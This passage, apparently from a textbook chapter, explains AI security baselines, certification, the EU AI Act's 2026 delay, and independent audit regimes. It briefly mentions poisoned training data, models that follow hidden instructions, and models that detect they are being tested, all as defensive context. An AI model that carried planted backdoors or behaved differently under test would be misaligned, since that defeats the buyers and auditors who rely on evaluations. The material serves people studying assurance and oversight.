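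A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the key and has not changed since it was signed, but not that the model is harmless. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned model. Developers therefore also need to record the provenance of their data, including where and when they obtained each part. If somebody later reports that a website contained poisoned data, developers can check whether they used that site and which models they trained on the data.

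Some weaknesses will be discovered only once the system is in use. The company needs a public contact address for outsiders to report them, people who can judge the reports, and a way to test and deliver fixes. Programmers can often fix ordinary software by correcting a faulty line of code, but a model that follows hidden instructions may have no such line. The company may therefore have to take a tool away from the agent until it has a better solution, and it should decide in advance who can order this.

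### What the security baselines can attest

A security baseline is a minimum set of measures that organisations are supposed to take. Britain published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI drew on it for a technical specification in April and a European standard, EN 304 223, in December. The standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

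ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from its design to its disposal. It requires developers and operators to analyse threats, give the system only the permissions it needs, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and test the system before release. Developers must also publish hashes of the model components they supply and document how they obtained public training data. The standard recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers and repeating the security tests after a major update. ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite these controls.

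A travel company that meets the standard can show that it took these measures, but it cannot conclude that its agent will withstand the fraudster, because the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the standard's entry in the catalogue of Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no EU directive or regulation for it, so meeting the standard does not appear to give a company a legal presumption that it complies with EU law.

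*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency. It gives developers and testers common names for attacks and defences, and covers both predictive and generative AI. Testers can use it to show which classes of attack a test included. However, it sets no requirements to comply with, and a test that includes every class may still use weak attacks. NIST is also working on a set of controls.

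NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The name changed in October 2026 because an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. So far it has issued a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, so suppliers of agents have no finished overlay to meet.

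The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 (ISO/IEC, 2026), published on 14 October, explains the consequences of attacks on AI systems and how organisations can detect and mitigate them. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a specialist's description of the standard, reports that it covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each. The standard mostly leaves out accidents, dishonest insiders and the use of AI to attack other people. A company can use it to check whether its threat model is missing a known attack, but following the advice is not evidence that a particular defence works.

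| Baseline | What a supplier can show with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UK code and EN 304 223 | It took the listed security measures | Whether they stop a given attacker |
| NIST taxonomy | Which classes of attack its tests included | How strong the attacks were |
| NIST control overlays | Nothing final yet | Which controls the finished overlays will contain |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | It considered the known threats and countermeasures | Whether the countermeasures work in its system |

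### When safety and security conflict

Safety engineers prefer to keep a version that they have tested and approved, while security engineers want to repair a known weakness quickly. Suppose a flaw in the shuttle's remote link lets outsiders send it commands. A patch is available, but testing the shuttle with the patch would take 20 days. The operator estimates that there is a 1% chance each day that somebody will exploit the flaw, and that an attack would injure two people on average. Waiting would then lead to an expected

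(1 − 0.99^20) × 2 ≈ 0.36 injuries.

Installing the patch immediately has its own risk. If there is a 2% chance that it causes a braking fault, which would injure five people before anyone noticed, the expected number of injuries is 0.1. A safety team considering only accidents would have reason to wait, while a security team considering only attacks would have reason to install the patch at once. Together they might find a third option, such as disconnecting the remote link during the tests. Without the link, staff would have to drive out to stranded shuttles and could not stop a shuttle from the control room, so the operator has to include the resulting risk in the comparison.

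The 1% is a guess about what people will do. It may rise when the patch becomes public, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. At 10% a day, waiting would lead to about 1.8 expected injuries. The operator could make future conflicts easier to resolve by separating the remote link from the braking software, so that a patch to one requires little retesting of the other.

The teams can also disagree about what should happen when something goes wrong. For security, a hospital might lock an account after five wrong passwords, but a doctor who keeps mistyping a password in an emergency may then be unable to look up a patient's allergies. If the system instead fails open, letting everyone in when the login service breaks down, an attacker has a reason to break that service. Many hospitals compromise with "break-glass" access, which lets the doctor read the record immediately but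 logs the access and alerts the security staff. Somebody checks the next day whether there was a real emergency. This protects privacy less than a lock would, so it suits reading a record better than changing a prescription.

Zhao points out that safety mechanisms can give attackers new ways into a system, such as remote diagnosis, emergency maintenance passwords and wireless updates. An attacker could even exploit the shuttle's safe stop by triggering it in the whole fleet at once. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which the safety and security teams keep their own methods but exchange information at agreed points. At the first exchange, the shuttle's safety team could present its list of hazards, and the security team could work out how an attacker might cause each one. The security team would then propose controls, and the safety team would check what happens if a control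 blocks a legitimate command or responds too slowly. Somebody with authority over both teams has to settle any remaining conflicts and record the reasons in the safety case.

Separate teams are useful because hazard analysis and threat analysis require different skills, but this works only if the teams meet before the design is fixed. Once the operator has built the remote link into the braking software, the teams can still find the conflict but have few easy ways to resolve it.

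### Why a security claim expires

A security claim can lose its support even if nobody changes the system, because most AI systems contain a lot of ordinary software and people keep finding flaws in it. Organisations publish these flaws in a public catalogue, where each receives a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gave 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relayed a forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year.

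Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the flaws now appearing to AI-assisted searches. VulnCheck credits only 442 of them to Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in widely used software, so most of the increase has come from other researchers and companies. Changes in reporting may also have contributed, since Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* notes that reporting practices vary between organisations.

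Suppliers have to repair many more flaws as a result. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier. Repairs do not always keep up with discoveries. According to The Next Web, more than 150 of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had passed the company's disclosure deadline by July.

More known flaws do not necessarily lead to more successful attacks. According to VulnCheck, attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that in the first half of 2026, attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws. Software becomes more secure when defenders find and repair a flaw before attackers know about it.

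Still, if attackers exploit a steady share of vulnerabilities, the number they exploit grows with the total. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which makes the yearly rate about two thirds higher. (Google evidently counts more strictly than VulnCheck, since 1.4% of 100,000 would be 1,400.) The researchers think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches and attack systems whose owners have not installed them. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.

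Suppose one in 10,000 published flaws affects the shuttle's software. At the 2025 disclosure rate, the operator would learn of a new one about every 76 days. Google's researchers counted 10,740 disclosures in August 2026, and at that rate the operator would learn of one about every 29 days. If attackers exploit 1.4% of published flaws, the shuttle would face an exploited flaw only about once every five and a half years at the August rate, but the operator cannot know in advance which flaw it will be. An annual security review would therefore be out of date within about a month.

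The flaws were in the software all along, so a claim that the shuttle "has no vulnerabilities" would always have been false. The operator can make a more defensible claim, for example that version 4 contains no published flaw that an outsider can use to control the shuttle. That claim needs a date, a complete list of the shuttle's software components, and somebody who checks the list against new disclosures every day. The operator should also state what happens when a match appears, such as disconnecting the remote link within 24 hours. Installing patches within 30 days would have been too slow for users of BeyondTrust's software.

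## Standards and certification

Most buyers cannot repeat a supplier's tests or check its software against newly disclosed vulnerabilities every day, so they ask for a certificate. How much they can learn from the certificate depends on the issuer, the requirements it applied and what it examined.

### What an assessor can examine

ISO/IEC (2020) use the term "object" of conformity assessment for whatever has to meet the requirements. It can be a product, a process, a service, a person, an organisation, or a set of data. For the hospital's note-taking tool, an assessor could examine version 3 of the tool, the supplier's procedure for testing updates, the engineer who runs the tests, or the supplier as a whole. A certificate for one of these does not cover the others, even if all four show the same certifier's logo.

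Two assessors would probably agree on whether a tool meets a detailed requirement, such as recording the right dose in at least 999 of 1,000 test recordings, but they might well disagree on whether a supplier meets a general one, such as "addresses risks to patients".

A successful assessment ends in a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. The statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it and a certification if an independent body does. An independent body's statement about a certifier or laboratory is called an accreditation. An assessment by a consultant who works on the supplier's behalf and under its control is not independent. According to ISO/IEC, none of these statements is by itself a legal guarantee.

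### From a standard to a certificate that other countries accept

Suppose a Swedish hospital receives a certificate that a Korean certifier issued to a Korean supplier. The hospital can rely on it only if several organisations have done their work:

1. A committee writes a standard containing the requirements.
2. A scheme owner, such as a trade association, decides how certifiers should check them, for example how many samples to take.
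3. The certifier examines the object, decides whether it meets the requirements and issues the certificate. It repeats some of the checks later, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.
4. An accreditation body examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial.
5. Accreditation bodies from different countries assess each other and agree to recognise each other's work.

Certifying a product requires different skills from certifying a management system. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) lists the standards that accreditation bodies apply: ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, 17020 for inspectors, 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems, and 17065 for certifiers of products. A certifier accredited only for management systems is therefore not accredited to certify a product such as a note-taking tool.

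Until the end of 2025, two international organisations, IAF and ILAC, ran the agreements in the last step. A single body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has since replaced both organisations, and one agreement now covers the same fields (IAF, 2026). Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Existing accreditations remain valid during the change.

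This saves suppliers from paying for the same assessment in every country. But nobody further along the chain tests the tool again after certification. If the standard leaves out errors about allergies, the hospital won't know about them, even if everyone does their job correctly.

### Management certificates, product certificates and self-declarations

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI work. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards body, lists it as a European standard. An organisation that follows it adopts a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard does not set a maximum error rate for any product.

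Certifiers who audit against ISO/IEC 42001 follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and additional ones in ISO/IEC 42006, according to *A Guide to the ISO/IEC 42000 Series* by SGS, which sells certification. A management certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Auditors look at a sample of the organisation's work. The certificate may cover only one office or one line of products, so a buyer should read its scope.

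| Statement | Who makes it | What they examined | What the hospital still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certifier | How the supplier manages its AI work | How good are the notes? |
| Product certificate | A certifier | One version of the tool | Is this our version, and were the test patients like ours? |
| Self-declaration | The supplier | Whatever the declaration names | Who checked, and can we see the records? |

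A self-declaration can rest on better evidence than a certificate. For example, a hospital learns more about an AI tool from a supplier's published results of 2,000 test consultations than from a certificate based only on a review of the supplier's risk policy.

Product certification for AI is less developed. ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to help scheme owners design assessment schemes for AI systems, but ISO lists it as a draft on which its members are commenting. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, which is helping to write it, describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17067, the general standard for product certification schemes. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the deadline for public comments in Germany. After the standard is finished, somebody will still have to write the scheme for note-taking tools and decide which recordings to use and which errors matter.

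### Standards for AI in safety functions

A safety function prevents or limits harm, as the shuttle's emergency braking does. The main international document on using AI for this purpose is ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024. According to DIN (2025), it is meant to make developers aware of AI's properties, risk factors and limits, and of the methods available. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop ordinary safety functions.

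The report also sorts AI technologies by how well engineers can assure them. Existing safety standards are sufficient for some, others need additional methods, and for the rest nobody has identified adequate methods. The shuttle's pedestrian detector would probably belong to the middle group. The testing company Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* notes that a technical report contains guidance and no mandatory requirements, so a certifier cannot certify the brakes against one.

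Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can set requirements. The comment period on a committee draft of its third part, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

The car industry has moved faster. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the older car standards ISO 26262 (on faults) and ISO 21448 (on inadequate functions) to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the safety requirements for the component, its data, and the argument that it is safe enough. None of the three standards sets a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss, so even if the shuttle's supplier followed them all, it would still have to justify its limit of one in 10,000 in the safety case.

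### Does a certified organisation make safe products?

Suppliers often advertise a management certificate next to a product, and buyers may infer that the product is safe. Written out, the inference is:

1. A competent certifier found that the supplier's management system meets the standard.
2. A supplier whose system meets the standard controls the risks of its products well.
3. If a supplier controls those risks well, each of its products is safe.

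Therefore the note-taking tool is safe.

The first premise may be true, although the auditors saw only a sample. The second is doubtful because the supplier largely chooses its own objectives and limits. It could accept one wrong dose in 100 notes, record that decision properly and follow its procedure. The third is false because good management does not guarantee a good product.

People who accept the inference often commit the fallacy of composition, which is to assume that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. The supplier may have reviewed its data, trained its staff and documented its tests, each in line with the standard, and the resulting tool may still confuse "fifteen" with "fifty". The components of the Boeing 737 MAX met their requirements too. (Moving from the certified organisation to one of its products is, strictly speaking, closer to the reverse mistake,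 the fallacy of division.)

A company can have a certified quality system and still sell a defective product, as the French company PIP did. It filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved and supervised its quality system. The certifier announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the law at the time to examine devices or make unannounced visits. EU medical device law now requires unannounced visits.

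A defender of management certificates can accept all this and still argue that a certificate is some evidence of safety. Suppose 60% of careful suppliers have one and 30% of careless suppliers do. A hospital that initially thought a supplier was equally likely to be careful or careless should be 67% confident that it is careful after learning that it is certified. The certificate is therefore useful for choosing which suppliers to consider, but it is far less informative than a good test of the tool.

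The better defence of certifying how a supplier tests and approves each version is that the certificate stays relevant for longer. If the supplier changes its language model every month, a certificate for version 3 soon describes a tool that nobody uses. Waymo's combined record is similarly evidence about its release process. Product tests also depend on good management, because somebody has to know which version they tested and tell customers when it fails. A certificate for the supplier's process can therefore support a claim about future versions, provided that the hospital has separate evidence that the approved versions work.

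Some evidence suggests that management standards improve results. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing worker safety. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. The results for general quality management are weaker. Levine and Toffel (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those adopting ISO 9001 had higher survival and growth rates than similar companies. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Neither study measured whether the companies' products became safer.

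The British government says that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its information security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme certifies specific measures, such as installing updates promptly, so it resembles a product test more than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Careful organisations are more likely to join, so the controls may have caused only part of the difference.

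### The European route to market

The EU's AI Act uses all of these kinds of assessment. For example, a hospital might buy one program that sorts applications for nursing jobs and another that reads mammograms. The companies that develop these programs and sell them under their own names are "providers" under the Act.

Each provider first determines whether its system is high-risk. The law lists uses that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A system on the list can still not count as high-risk if it has only a minor role, such as a narrow procedural task. Separately, the mammogram program is high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess under existing product law. AI that serves as a safety component of such a product is also high-risk. A driverless shuttle follows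 vehicle law instead, and the EU still has to add corresponding requirements to that law.

Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also need a quality management system. The requirements are general. For example, the law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no percentage.

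Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that three European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, develop them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard complies with the law. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still prove that the system breaks the law, and a provider may demonstrate compliance without following the standard.

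The next step is the conformity assessment. The provider of the CV-sorting program does this itself, following the procedure in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the legal text. The provider checks its quality system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation. The mammogram program goes to a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to carry out assessments under EU law.

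The European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, assess their own systems if they have fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body examines the quality system and the technical documentation, and then continues to supervise the quality system. It can also ask for training data or more tests.

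Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. If a notified body took part in the procedure, its number appears beside the mark. On the CV-sorting program, the mark means only that the provider says the program complies. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a continually learning system do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them from the start.

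Jacobs and colleagues, who work for DAkkS, identify two weaknesses in the product route. First, it makes an AI component high-risk only if existing law already requires an outside assessment of the product, even though the AI may be what makes the product dangerous. Most custom-made medical devices need no such assessment, so AI software made to guide one patient's treatment could escape the high-risk rules although an error might kill the patient. Second, some product procedures did not include an audit of the quality system. An amendment in July 2026 required that audit for every high-risk system on the product route, which closed the second gap, at least on paper.

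### The 2026 delay

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as CV-sorting. It moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as mammogram software, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also placed AI in machinery under the machinery law, which has to offer consistent protection by 2 August 2028.

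The delay happened mainly because the standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says that the Commission requested them in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 they decided that drafts that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure" and says that comments from the enquiry will be considered for the next version of the standards.

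Only one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, has been completed so far. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and the others were still in development that month. EN 18286 covers only the provider's quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". Following it supports no presumption that a CV-sorting program, for example, is accurate or treats women fairly. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Their developers can use a code of practice, but it carries no presumption of conformity.

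Supporters of the delay argue that providers would otherwise have had to guess what the law requires, and perhaps pay for compliance work twice. Notified bodies were not ready either. If the duties had started on time, every provider of a biometric system would have needed an outside assessment, because no standards existed that would allow self-assessment.

Compliance costs more per system for companies that sell few systems. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical AI system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. But a study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000. At €260,000, this setup would cost more than the product itself for a company that sells one AI system, and €13,000 per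 system for a company that sells 20. These estimates predate the final law and today's general-purpose models. The amendment extends a simplified quality management system, previously available only to the smallest companies, to all small and medium-sized ones.

Opponents of the delay can point to the people who apply for jobs before the new requirements apply. The delay also has an effect after the new date, because a provider that sells the first unit of a system before then can generally keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as its design stays the same. This rewards companies for releasing systems early and leaving them unchanged.

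Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for changing too little. She considers the law's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and argues that the EU has only gained time. The extra time may also be too short. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but the final law fixed the dates. If the standards are late again, providers will again face a deadline without them in December 2027.

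The case for waiting is good where a duty depends on a notified body or a technical method that nobody has agreed on. It is weaker for duties that a provider can fulfil without a harmonised standard, such as keeping logs and writing down known risks, and lawmakers could have let those duties start in 2026.

### Should private bodies write the details of public law?

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies. Lawmakers rely on them because engineers know more than legislators about how to test, for example, a mammogram program, and can revise a standard without amending the law. Their joint AI committee includes experts from industry, academia and civil society. The European Commission decides whether to publish a reference to each standard. If the two bodies do not produce a standard, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" instead.

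Critics reply that technical details can decide political questions. Suppose a CV-sorting program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. Engineers can specify how to measure this difference, but they can't determine from technical expertise alone whether four percentage points are acceptable. Large companies can also send staff to years of standards meetings more easily than a charity for job applicants can, and outsiders have less influence on the first version of a standard if their comments are left until the next.

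Access is another problem, because standards bodies usually sell their documents. DIN charges at least €76.70 for the draft of ISO/IEC 42007. In 2024, in a case about toy safety standards, the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

The critics' case is strongest for limits on harm and discrimination. Committees could still write the test methods, while a legislature or regulator sets the limits and is publicly accountable for them. If a standard requires each provider to choose and justify its own limit, the company selling the CV-sorting program sets the limit and, under the current rules, also assesses itself.

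## Audit by independent assessors

In an audit, auditors examine a system or an organisation against stated criteria and report a finding, which can be unfavourable. A good report describes what they examined, what they left out and where they found problems. A certificate shows a buyer that an object met a standard, but usually includes little about what the certifier found.

### Audit, evaluation and certification

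An audit compares findings with a criterion and reports whether they meet it, though people often call any outside assessment an audit. An evaluation measures what a system does and need not compare the result with a requirement. If testers play 2,000 recorded consultations to the hospital's note-taking tool and find a wrong dose in four of the notes, they have evaluated it. The result becomes part of an audit when somebody compares it with, for example, a rule that at most one note in 1,000 may contain a wrong dose, and reports that the tool fails. Auditors can also examine what testing the tool would not reveal, such as whether the supplier investigates doctors' complaints.

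Certifiers often base their decision on an audit, but a supplier can also commission an audit without seeking a certificate.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, calls all these activities "third-party assessment" when outsiders carry them out (*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026). It expects outsiders to have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and to bring a wider range of expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what the assessors want to know, and hiring an outsider does not solve that problem.

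### What a favourable report depends on

Suppose the hospital receives a report that says "We found no significant problems with the tool." That sentence could come from either of these audits:

| | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The supplier's own policy | At most one wrong dose in 1,000 notes |
| Scope | Adults in the heart clinic | All eight clinics, including patients with interpreters |
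| Access | 50 notes that the supplier selected | The tool, its test results, complaints and staff |
| Competence | Specialists in financial controls | Auditors, doctors and language-model engineers |
| Independence | The firm helped design the supplier's controls | The firm has no other business with the supplier |
| Publication | The supplier decides | The auditors publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets |

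Auditors may have access to a system's outputs, to the model's internals, or to the supplier's staff and records. With outputs alone, auditors of a medical note-taking tool can play recordings to it and discover that it confuses "fifteen" with "fifty", but they may not be able to tell why, or whether customers use the same version. With access to the internals, they can look for causes, such as signals that the model has detected a test. From staff and records, they can learn that the supplier received 40 complaints about missing allergies and closed them unread. None of these kinds of access replaces the others, because a supplier with perfect records can still sell a tool that writes bad notes.

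Financial interests can compromise an auditor's independence, and so can reviewing its own earlier work or hoping for a job with the client. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls it helped design and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the example doesn't depend on this interest.

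A favourable audit report is weaker evidence when the supplier can choose which reports to publish. Suppose an auditor gives favourable reports on 95% of good tools and 20% of bad ones. A hospital that began with even odds should be 83% confident that the tool is good after reading a favourable report. Now suppose the supplier can hire three such auditors in secret and publish only the best report. If the auditors' errors are independent, a bad tool will get at least one favourable report 49% of the time, and the hospital should be only 67% confident after reading the published one. The hospital should ask whether the supplier commissioned any other audits and whether it could have withheld this one.

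### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City began enforcing the first law requiring bias audits of commercial algorithms in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tools every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio, but the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

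For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance".

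Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the level below which a common rule of thumb flags possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but employers that saw bad results could also have avoided publishing them by dropping the tool or deciding that the law did not apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

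Enforcement was also weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Better auditors would not have helped much, because most employers never published an audit.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

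In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to commission yearly audits. They did so, but the auditors' figures were often false. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to it for two years, while the rest continued as before. The new arrangement made several changes at once:

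- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator.

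Because the factories were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the new arrangement as a whole caused the improvement, but weaker evidence about any single part. The repeat measurements might have kept auditors honest even if factories had still chosen them, and nobody knows whether assigning auditors at random would have worked with the old, lower fees.

The conflict of interest carries over to AI most directly, because an auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has the same reason to please it as an auditor who depends on a factory. Checking the auditor's conclusions is harder for AI. Particles in smoke have a legal limit, and a second technician can measure them again, whereas two competent, honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate". A regulator could still have a second team rerun a sample of the tests on a frozen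 version of the model and check whether the auditor interviewed the people it listed.

Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors with no ties to the developer. Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of factories. If only three firms can examine a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) and two of them already advise its developer, only one is left to assign. The Gujarat arrangement looks much easier to adopt for hiring tools and medical software, which have many suppliers and more routine tests.

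### Illinois requires yearly audits

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first American state law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information, but not to have anyone check it every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit duty to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028 they must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of weapons assistance,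 unsupervised conduct or loss of control. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the act's section on frameworks, including whether it follows the framework it wrote. But the developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a favourable report does not mean that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a framework lets the developer release any model that gives no help on at least 95% of weapons-related questions, the auditor can confirm that the developer applied the rule but has no duty to say that 95% is too low.

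The act's independence rules are stricter in some respects than those of the old system in Gujarat. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The auditor must show competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but doesn't need state approval.

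The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions protect secrets but make it harder to check the auditor's reasoning later. The act does not expressly mention staff interviews or experiments on the model, so auditors and developers may disagree about whether "materials" covers them.

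The report must describe the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest, material departures from the requirements, and the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but should explain the redactions as far as it can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Another section exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, but the act gives them no express right to demand one. A regulator with only the redacted report would struggle to judge whether the redactions were justified.

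The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any developer the duty covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. Members of the public cannot sue under the act.

### California registers auditors, and Virginia studies them

California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither obliges a developer to commission an audit.

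AB 1405 regulates people who sell audits. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register from 2029 if they assess controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs in order to comply with state law. A consultant who tests the accuracy of a hospital's notes for other reasons would apparently not have to register. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the bill more broadly, saying that it prohibits unregistered people from conducting an AI audit.

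Registered auditors may not examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers dropped that rule, so auditors can start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

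One of the act's most useful provisions requires the report to list matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access or evidence. A reader could then tell whether the auditor found no problems with the complaints procedure or the supplier did not show the auditor the complaints. However, the auditor gives the report to the client, and the act does not require either of them to publish it.

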